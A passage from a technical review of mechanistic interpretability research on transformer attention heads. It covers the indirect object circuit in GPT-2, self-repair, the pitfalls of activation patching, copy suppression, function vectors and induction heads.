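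Path patching from each head to the final residual stream identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) that raise the logit of the correct name. Their average attention weight on that name was 0.59. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed a thousand names through the heads' OV matrices. The input name was among the five highest outputs at least 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name mover heads. Two other heads lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to.

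The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching the paths into their queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When these heads received information from the changed prompts, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads read mainly from the second "John", so the researchers traced their values in turn and found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads:

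| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
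| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Here the induction heads help pass the position of the first "John" to the S-Inhibition heads, rather than doing their usual job of predicting the token that followed it. An analyst who knew only their scores on repeated random tokens would have got their role in this task wrong.

The S-Inhibition heads could be passing on either the repeated name or its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the originals. The table gives the right name's lead after each patch.

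| Name information | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both the position and name information were swapped, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The results fit a sum in which position contributes 2.31 and the name contributes 0.99, and the sign of each depends on whether it is original or swapped. The heads therefore use both, but position matters more than twice as much as the name.

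To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. The lead fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of it. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did at least as well, so the 87% is weak evidence that the list of heads is complete. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether their leads are still similar. They were for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search found sets for which the leads differed by as much as 3.09, so the model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues also left all the feed-forward layers in place. Removing all of these layers except the first made the model unable to do the task, and the circuit does not explain what they contribute.

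The circuit suggested a way to make the model fail. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

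### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing all three name movers at once reduced the lead by only 5%, even though they seemed to be the main source of the answer. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers gone, other heads had become the main contributors. Four of the eight heads they labeled as backups behaved much like name movers, while the other four varied more. The negative heads also pushed less strongly against the answer, and one of them began to support it.

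Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

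McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers rather than single heads. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how each later layer's direct contribution changed. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, with changes in later layers restoring about 70% of the logit that the ablation removed. When they ablated layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

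Two processes contribute to that 70%. Sometimes a later attention layer supplies more of the answer, as the backup heads do. In other cases, a later feed-forward layer had been cancelling part of the removed layer's output and now has less to cancel. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later layer subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The usual measure counts the other 0.7 as repair, even though no component has taken over the head's function. In McGrath and colleagues' results, reduced cancellation accounted for more of the response at greater depths, and for almost all of it at layer 23.

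Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after removing single heads, using ordinary text. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was measured on up to a million tokens in models from several families, focusing on the 2% of tokens that each head supported most. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though the amount varied greatly across heads and tokens. Sometimes removing a head that had been helping improved the model's performance.

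Normalisation alone produced much of the self-repair. On average across many layers, it made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because they calculated it by limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. A few neurons produced another part. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

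This makes it less likely that models have components that serve only as backups. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components each refine the current prediction, and that when an earlier head does a job, its output also indicates to later heads that the job is done. If so, removing the earlier head also removes that signal, and a later head can do the job instead. They found that the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been removed, which supports this explanation. But other components did not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads, so the explanation does not fit every head.

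A small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a head does nothing, because self-repair can hide the head's effect. Self-repair is usually partial, so ablating the most important heads still tends to cause a noticeable drop. The risk of error is greater for heads near the threshold for inclusion, where differences in the amount of repair can determine which heads an analyst includes.

### Does an effect carry over when another head changes?

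A circuit diagram combines results from many separate patches. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one head at a time generally cannot test whether a head's effect would stay the same after a change to an earlier head. If patching a head changes the answer by 0.5, a reader may be wrong to assume that the head would still contribute 0.5 after such a change.

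Let A be an earlier head and B a later one. When the analyst patches A, B recomputes its output in response. The experiment therefore never shows what happens when A changes while B keeps its original output, or when A changes and B takes a particular replacement. These are the two results an analyst needs. In this made-up example, the numbers are the right answer's lead:

| | B original | B replaced |
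|---|---|---|
| A original | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A replaced | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Replacing B lowers the lead by 2.0 when A is intact but by only 1.5 when A has changed. The interaction is 0.5 − 2.0 − 1.0 + 3.0 = 0.5. If it were zero, replacing B would lower the lead by the same amount in both cases.

Kadu and colleagues measured all four conditions for the S-Inhibition and name mover heads in GPT-2 small. In a typical run, the interaction was only 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, though the largest single value in a run was typically 17%. They also found small interactions in all eight templates in a second experiment on 24 new prompts. These results support adding the two effects, but only for fixed outputs. Because the researchers set the name mover's output themselves, they did not test the main connection in the circuit, through which the S-Inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

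Single patches miss more as the number of heads grows. For idealised connections in which each head's output is a linear function of the earlier ones, Kadu and colleagues considered all explanations that are polynomials of degree three or less. Single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of this class untested with two heads and 71% with five. Trained models are not exactly linear, and single patches never missed an interaction completely in the 185 runs they examined. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that single patches were most likely to miss was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both places at once.

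### Metrics, sites and directions

The same patch can look important or trivial depending on how the analyst measures the answer. Suppose it reduces the right answer's logit lead over its only rival by 2. If the lead falls from 4 to 2, the answer's probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88 and the model still gets it right. If the lead falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27 and the model gets it wrong. The logit difference falls by the same amount in both cases, but accuracy falls only in the second. If a head has a small effect on each of many prompts, accuracy may not change at all. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) mentions such a case in the model OLMoE, where S-Inhibition heads affected the logit difference but not the accuracy.

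The effect of a patch also depends on where it is applied. Patching the residual stream at one position replaces everything earlier layers stored there, while patching one head's output replaces much less. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream to find the relevant layers and positions, then moving to single heads and finally to paths. Within a head, patching the query tests the effect of where the head attends from the current position, and patching the value tests the effect of what it moves. Patching one may change the model's output even when patching the other does not.

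An analyst can also patch a single direction within a head's output, to test, say, whether that direction carries a person's name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, suppose a head's output has two coordinates. The first is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". Later components read only the second, which is always 0 on ordinary text. The output is therefore (1, 0) for "Mary" and (−1, 0) for "John".

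Swapping the whole output doesn't change the answer, because the second coordinate, the one that affects the answer, stays at 0. If the analyst instead swaps only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1), which is (0.5, 0.5) for "Mary" and (−0.5, −0.5) for "John", the output changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second coordinate is now −1, a value it never takes on ordinary text, and the answer changes. The patch has activated a dormant pathway, but the analyst could mistake this for evidence that the head stores the name along (1, 1).

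The term "illusion" is debatable, because the patch does control the answer, which may be all that someone who wants to steer the model needs. A model may also spread one piece of information over several directions, some of which later layers do not read, so an unread part does not by itself discredit a direction. But a direction helps explain the model's behavior only if the part that later layers read varies on ordinary inputs. The analyst can check this by patching the read and unread parts separately and by comparing the result with a patch of the whole head. In this example, patching the direction changes the answer but patching the whole head does not, which is a clear warning sign.

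### How much circuits vary

Patching scores also vary from prompt to prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate. The analyst samples pairs of prompts, averages each component's scores, and applies a rule to decide which components to keep, so different prompts, corruptions or thresholds can produce a different circuit from the same model. According to the paper, researchers seldom report uncertainty or test how stable their circuits are.

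For example, if a head's average effect over 100 pairs is 0.10 logits and the standard deviation is 0.60, the standard error is 0.06. The 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.22, so the head may have no effect. With 400 pairs and the same average and standard deviation, the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. If the rule is to keep heads above 0.08, neither sample is large enough to decide whether this head belongs in the circuit. The analyst can show this uncertainty by resampling the prompts many times, repeating the whole selection each time, and reporting how often each head is selected. Pairs that share a template are not fully independent, so it is safer to resample whole templates.

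### Choosing which heads to test

A large model has too many heads to test every combination, and testing them one at a time misses redundancy. For example, Xu identified four heads in the first layer of a small model that had learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing each head alone lowered accuracy from 0.84 to between 0.60 and 0.83, and the four losses add up to 0.37. Removing all four together lowered accuracy by 0.69, to 0.15.

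Xu found these heads by measuring how varied their outputs are. The measure, the participation ratio, comes from the singular values σ_k of a head's outputs over many prompts:

PR = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k² / Σ_j σ_j²

The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction, 2 if they spread equally over two directions, and 1.38 if the two shares are 0.9 and 0.1. In the small model, the ratio for the four heads rose from about 2 to over 20 as the model learned the task, because the heads began to read from a different place in each text. Xu's full method adds up the ratio over training, so it requires saved checkpoints. Where none exist, Xu suggests using several samples of text on the final model.

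How varied a head's output is does not show the head's function, so Xu next measures attention. For induction, Xu measures prefix matching and keeps heads that attend to the correct token at least 50 times as much as they would under uniform attention. Xu then removes the selected heads together and compares the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
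|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than the random ones in Pythia and OLMo, but in OLMoE, intervening on random heads did nearly three quarters as much damage as intervening on the selected ones. All three models were also poor at the test to begin with. OLMo, for example, fell from 20 right answers out of 2,000 to 1.

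The attention test contributes more than the spectral ranking to finding the right heads. In Pythia 410M, removing the six heads with the highest spectral scores lowered accuracy only from 3.7% to 2.1%. Removing the 11 heads that passed the attention test lowered it to zero, and only 3 of those 11 had spectral scores in the top 30. The spectral ranking also missed heads in a second copy of the small model, trained from a different random start. Removing the four first-layer heads from that copy hurt performance slightly more than removing the four that the ranking selected.

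Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, start from the task instead and need no hypothesis about attention. They zero many random groups of heads, record the accuracy after each, and work out which heads best explain the losses. If y lists the accuracies and each row of Φ marks which heads were missing, they look for a list of effects x such that

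y ≈ baseline + Φx

Heads far outnumber measurements, so many different sets of head effects would fit the data. Lasso regression chooses among them by adding a penalty that drives most of the effects to zero. This step fits a small statistical model, so the method is not strictly training-free, but every measurement is an ordinary ablation, and the analyst can test the selected heads directly.

Bair and colleagues compared a greedy search with testing heads one at a time, using school mathematics problems and a model with 1,024 heads. The greedy search removes the most damaging head, then tests all the others again, until it has removed five.

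| Method | Evaluations | Fall in accuracy after removing five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 points |
| Each head once | 1,024 | 47.9 points |
| Compressed sensing | 100 | 48.4 points |

The saving is large, but the 48.4-point fall was a favourable result. Over three random seeds, the fall with 100 evaluations averaged 40.6 points (standard deviation 6.8). Accuracy on general benchmarks fell by only about one point, so the heads are fairly specific to mathematics. The choice of heads was less stable than the size of the fall. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average a third of the five heads that mattered most when tested singly, and with 300 just over half. Bair and colleagues attribute this to two heads causing most of the damage, which leaves the other places on the list to heads that matter little. Earlier work on arithmetic had independently identified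 the same two heads, one of which tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

The method assumes that the effects of removing heads roughly add up, which is false when heads are redundant. Even so, removing random groups can reveal redundant heads that single ablations miss. If two heads can each do a job alone, removing only one has no effect. But if a fifth of the random groups that remove one head also remove the other, the job fails in that fifth, and the regression attributes part of the effect to each head.

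In several models, the search also found heads in the first two layers whose removal harmed performance on almost every task. Zeroing one such head in Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics and 38 on general benchmarks, and on one coding test the model wrote only repeated punctuation. Bair and colleagues conclude that these heads support core functions. But some of the damage may come from zero ablation itself, especially since another of these heads attends overwhelmingly to the first token and may help to set up the attention sink. Replacing each head's output with its mean would help to separate the two explanations.

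### Controls to look for

Researchers who ablate a head should report what replaced its output and which prompts the replacement came from, and they should repeat the main experiment with a different kind of replacement. If only zero ablation produces the effect, the head may be supplying a constant rather than information about the prompt. For patching, they should report results in both directions or explain why one direction is enough.

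A comparison with random heads needs several sets, because a single set can be badly misleading. In one of Xu's tests on Pythia 1B, removing a random set of heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Removing eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, with an average of 8%. Xu could not find a consistent explanation.

Testing the model on other tasks shows whether the removed heads are specific to the task being studied. In Xu's small model, removing all 16 heads in the first layer lowered recall of the code word to 0.13, barely below the level after removing only the four selected heads. But removing all 16 raised the model's loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96, while removing the four raised it to 1.82.

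If removing a head has little effect, the analyst should measure the direct contributions of later heads again after the removal. This method revealed the backup name movers. As a further test, the analyst can remove suspected substitutes together with the head. The final results should come from fresh prompts, with uncertainty intervals that reflect the number of templates as well as prompts.

Very small effects need to be checked against rounding error. Kadu and colleagues reran their experiment in a different order and with different batch sizes, which should change only the rounding. All 281 measurements on the circuit's heads were more than ten times the rounding error, but only 111 of the 268 on comparison heads were. They therefore reported the comparison between the two groups as unresolved.

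## Judging a claim about what a head computes

A claim such as "this head suppresses copying" or "this head selects addition" needs several kinds of evidence. For one head, evidence from its weights, its behaviour on ordinary text and its effect on predictions largely supports the claim about copying. Claims that a head carries an operation such as addition have passed three tests but failed a fourth.

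### A head that suppresses copying

On indirect object identification, two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, which makes them look harmful. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), on ordinary web text. They concluded that it mainly corrects the model's tendency to repeat words, in three steps:

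1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

Suppose the logits before the head acts are 12.0 for "love" and 11.5 for "war", and the head subtracts 1.0 from "love". If these were the only candidates, the probability of "war" would rise from 38% to 62%.

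To find typical cases, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with its mean and examined the 5% of predictions that worsened most. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample from this group, all three steps were visible. The logit lens showed a token from the text among the model's top ten predictions, the head gave that token its highest or second-highest attention weight, and it was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most.

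The head's weights support the same conclusion. McDougall and colleagues computed the head's OV table after passing the embeddings through the first feed-forward network. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words, and "of" and "their" are among the least suppressed tokens. On real text, in 78% of the cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed.

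They made a similar table for the QK matrix. With the matrices defined as before, it is

N = Uᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ F(E)ᵀ

Each row stands for a token the model is predicting, and each column for a token the head could attend to. In 95.7% of rows, the largest entry was for the predicted token itself. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this result could also arise if the head simply attended to earlier copies of the current token. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced the predicted token's unembedding direction with the current token's processed embedding. The match became much weaker, which supports their account.

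### How much of the head's effect the account reproduces

A head could produce all these results and also do much else. To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its output. They kept the contributions from only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the other contributions with their means. From each contribution they kept, they retained only the part that lowered the logit of the token it came from.

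They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If D_rule is the average divergence with only copy suppression left, and D_mean is the average divergence when a mean replaces the head's whole direct effect, then

share reproduced = 1 − D_rule / D_mean

The share was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where removing the head changed the output most. Restricting only which tokens contributed gave 95.2%, and restricting only what the head wrote gave 81.1%.

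The 76.9% depends on several choices, the first of which is the measure. Copy suppression reproduced 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute change in loss. The head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, and these opposite effects can cancel in the average but not in the absolute change.

The test also keeps the head's real attention weights on the tokens it retains, so it checks which tokens matter and what the head writes about them, but not how strongly the head attends to each. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the predicted token's direction in the query, they recovered 25% of the effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, but the method was then no longer training-free. Something else in the query also affects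 the head's attention, and they do not know what it represents.

Comparison with other heads also weakens the result a little. The procedure recovered more of the effect for head 10.7 than for any other head in the last three layers, but it also recovered more than half for many of the others, so a score of 50% would have been poor evidence of copy suppression.

The label is slightly inaccurate, and McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may be a better one. In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

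The account does well on tasks that earlier researchers had studied separately. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 does more than any other head in the model to lower the logit of the token that an induction head would promote. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies the same two negative heads, which in that setting mainly lower the probability of the country named in the prompt. One rule covers all these cases, so "negative name mover" correctly described the head on one task but was too narrow as a general description.

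There is less evidence from other models. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in Pythia. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) finds a head in each of three Pythia models that attends to the repeated name in the indirect object task and helps the model avoid it. Suppression improves the answer here because the repeated name is wrong.

### Copy suppression and self-repair

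Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the indirect object circuit. The name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads then lower that token's logit. If an analyst removes the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less, which offsets part of the loss.

McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the correct name's lead before the removal (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the repair is its change, y − x, divided by the sum of the changes in all later components. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair. To check the cause, they replaced what these heads received from the name movers with the corresponding output from prompts with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to the two names in the sentence.

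Unlike head 10.7, backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers predict it, so removing the name movers makes them attend to it and copy it more. Removing the name's unembedding direction from the name movers' output changed most backup heads very little, so they mostly respond to some other signal. The account of head 10.7 explains a substantial part of self-repair on this task, but not what activates the backup heads.

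### Four tests of a head's role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested a different kind of claim: that a head carries the operation a prompt asks for, such as addition. Quirke separates four properties:

- Necessity: removing the head harms the task more than it harms other tasks.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
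- Same-prompt repair: putting the head's original output back undoes the harm.
- Cross-prompt transfer: moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

Quirke studied the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and times. To find candidate heads, Quirke zeroed one head at a time and ranked the heads by the harm to one task minus the greatest harm to any other.

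The decodability test fits a very simple probe. It averages the head's outputs for each class of labelled prompt, then assigns a new output to the class with the nearest average. This step needs no optimisation, but it is not strictly training-free because it builds a classifier from labels.

The tests can give conflicting results, for example when Qwen answers questions about clock times. A source prompt might ask for the time three hours after 5:00 (8:00), and a target prompt for the time three hours before 5:00 (2:00). If a head carries "add", moving its output from the source prompt to the target prompt should push the model's answer towards 8:00.

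| Intervention | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the five selected heads | Log probability of the right answer falls by 1.875 | Falls by at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Restore head 0.0 at prompt positions | Repairs 82% of the damage | Repairs 6% at answer positions |
| Move head 0.0's output to a prompt with the opposite operation | Log probability of the source prompt's answer rises by 1.209 | Rises by 1.338 when both prompts ask for the same operation |

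A fall of 1.875 in log probability divides the answer's probability by about 6.5, while a fall of 0.486 divides it by 1.6. The selected heads matter for questions about times. Head 0.0, the top-ranked of the five, has its effect while the model processes the question, as one would expect of a head that records which operation to perform.

Moving the head's output raised the score of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, but the score rose even more in the control, where both prompts ask for addition and the move can't change the operation. The scores of unrelated answers and answers in the wrong format rose too. The head's output evidently carries a broad mixture of information about the source prompt. That mixture may include the operation, but this experiment gives no evidence that it does. Moving the outputs of all five heads gave the same result, with a rise of 1.328 against 1.600 for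 the control.

Other heads failed more clearly. In Llama, restoring one head repaired all the damage on digit questions, but moving its output to another prompt changed the log probability of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001. A date head in Mistral gave almost the same result. None of the heads or sets of heads that Quirke tested for transfer met the standard, which also required the model's preferred answer to change.

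In Quirke's results, classifiers identified the kind of question from the selected sets of heads with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.93, but random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well. Information about the task seems to be available in many places, so finding it in a selected head is weak evidence about that head's role.

### Why a failed transfer does not prove absence

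Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, covering every model and every type at least once. Each type had only 25 questions, and the results for attention heads lack full confidence intervals. The tests show that the first three properties do not guarantee the fourth, but they do not establish how often the properties occur together.

A negative result also needs evidence that the method could have found a positive one. Quirke added a vector known to carry a task to a Qwen prompt that left the task unspecified, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt asked for the opposite task, the same vector had no effect. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction. The tests on heads required it to override an existing instruction, and this control does not show that it can.

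Quirke also trained three small transformers to add and subtract. One stored the operation compactly in the residual stream, and the intervention switched its answer in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two did not store the operation this way, so they could not serve as tests of the method. The result from the first model shows that overriding an instruction is possible in principle, but the intervention was on the residual stream of a toy model rather than on a head in a large one.

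The operation may also be spread over several heads or feed-forward layers, so that moving one head's output would not transfer all of it. The target prompt also still contains the word "before", which other heads can read and pass on. Their outputs could outweigh the moved output even if it does carry the operation.

Not every claim about a head predicts transfer of this kind. Under the copy suppression account, moving head 10.7's output from the sentence about love and war into an unrelated prompt should lower the logit of "love" there, but it need not make the model suppress whatever the new prompt repeats. Cross-prompt transfer tests whether a head's output works as a reusable instruction, so a failed transfer is evidence only against claims that imply it does.

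### Function vectors

Some outputs of attention heads work as reusable instructions. A model doing in-context learning works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it should answer "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about the task from the examples to the point where the model answers.

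They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, inserted one head's average output, and measured the change in the right answer's probability:

score(h) = P(right answer, with h's average inserted) − P(right answer)

Averaging over many tasks and prompts gave each head a single score. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they took the ten with the highest scores. The sum of those heads' average outputs on a task is the task's function vector:

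v_task = Σ_h (average output of head h on the task)

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model often made it perform the task. The percentages below are averages over six tasks, counting only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
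| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When a prompt mentioned a word and followed it with "means", GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. Adding function vectors in late layers had little effect, which suggests that they trigger later computation rather than supply the answer.

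*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that adding a function vector at 25 times its normal strength raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on a pattern-completion task from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%. With the function vector still added, removing nine heads that retrieve the answer reduced accuracy to 13%. It is therefore fair to say that the function-vector heads carry the task, but not that they perform it.

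### Which heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for both induction and function-vector behavior and took the top 2% by each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

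This relation affects the results of ablations. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples, as earlier studies had found. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test while leaving the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy substantially. Much of the drop in accuracy that researchers had attributed to induction therefore came from removing heads that scored highly on both measures.

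The answer changed under Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect on this measure, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Depending on the measure, "drives in-context learning" can therefore mean helping a model learn a task from a few examples or helping it use a long context to predict ordinary text.

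The comparison on few-shot tasks slightly favors the function-vector score, which already measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt selected heads using 26 few-shot tasks and tested them on 19 others, but heads that help with the first set are likely to help with the second whatever their mechanism. The result is strong evidence that the selected heads contribute to few-shot performance, but weaker evidence about how they do so.

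Later work also finds that both kinds of head contribute. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) confirms that function-vector heads matter for tasks that copying cannot solve. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares three models. On ordinary text, removing function-vector heads does more harm near the start, while the harm from removing induction heads grows with position. Induction heads eventually matter more for late tokens in the two models with unusual architectures or training, but function-vector heads matter more for few-shot tasks in all three.

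### Heads that represent a task without driving it

Function vectors transfer between prompts, but this does not show that they represent a task in the abstract. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether they do, using two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. The tests covered seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: questions in English, questions in another language, and multiple choice.

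They selected one set of heads by patching, much as Todd and colleagues had. For the other set, they measured the cosine similarity between a head's outputs on every pair of prompts, then tested whether prompts with the same relation had more similar outputs than prompts with different relations, regardless of format. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and a table containing 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for all others. This method, called representational similarity analysis, requires no training.

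The two methods chose different heads. The table gives the number that appeared on both lists.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The two lists share 28 heads, while two random lists of 100 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads would share about ten. But the heads that most affected the answer were not the ones that represented the relation most consistently.

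Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from ordinary questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues illustrated this with a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". The function vector from English antonym questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions promoted French antonyms instead, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors built from the consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when they came from English questions, 54 from French questions and 35 from multiple-choice questions.

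The consistent heads' vectors, however, did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the task, so they seem able to strengthen a task already present but not to introduce one. Patching between formats also failed to select these heads. An analyst who relied on similarity alone would correctly conclude that they represent antonyms, but might wrongly add that the model normally uses them to produce antonyms.

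### Heads with more than one role

A head's role can also change with the task. Kadem and Zheng point out that if a head has several functions, ablating it disrupts all of them, so the result shows that the head is important but not which function matters. The weight tables in MAPS suggest that heads with several functions are common, since many heads with one kind of relation also had another. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* raises the possibility that one function is spread over several heads, in which case it should not be attributed to any single head.

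Heads that respond to the same information can have opposite effects on the answer. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models examples labelled A or B according to a hidden rule about two numbers. Among the heads that responded to the labels, some favored the right answer and others worked against it. On one type of rule in Pythia 410M, zeroing the first group lowered the right answer's lead by 0.25 in log probability, and zeroing the second raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups changed the lead by 0.00, so an analyst who removed all these heads together would have concluded that they did nothing.

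This example is limited because the models were only a little better than guessing, with accuracies of 55% to 61% on a choice between two answers. The exact cancellation also depended on zero ablation. When Han-yu Wang replaced the heads' outputs with mean outputs instead of zeros, removing both groups lowered the lead by 0.17. The opposing effects appeared with both methods.

The heads that opposed the right answer on the rule task supported the right answer on an antonym task, where zeroing them lowered the logit of the correct antonym by 1.56. "Opposes the right answer" therefore describes these heads' behavior on the rule task, just as "negative name mover" described head 10.7's behavior on sentences about names. Researchers found a more general rule that explains when head 10.7 helps and when it harms, but nobody has yet found one for the Pythia heads.

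### When different circuits do the same thing

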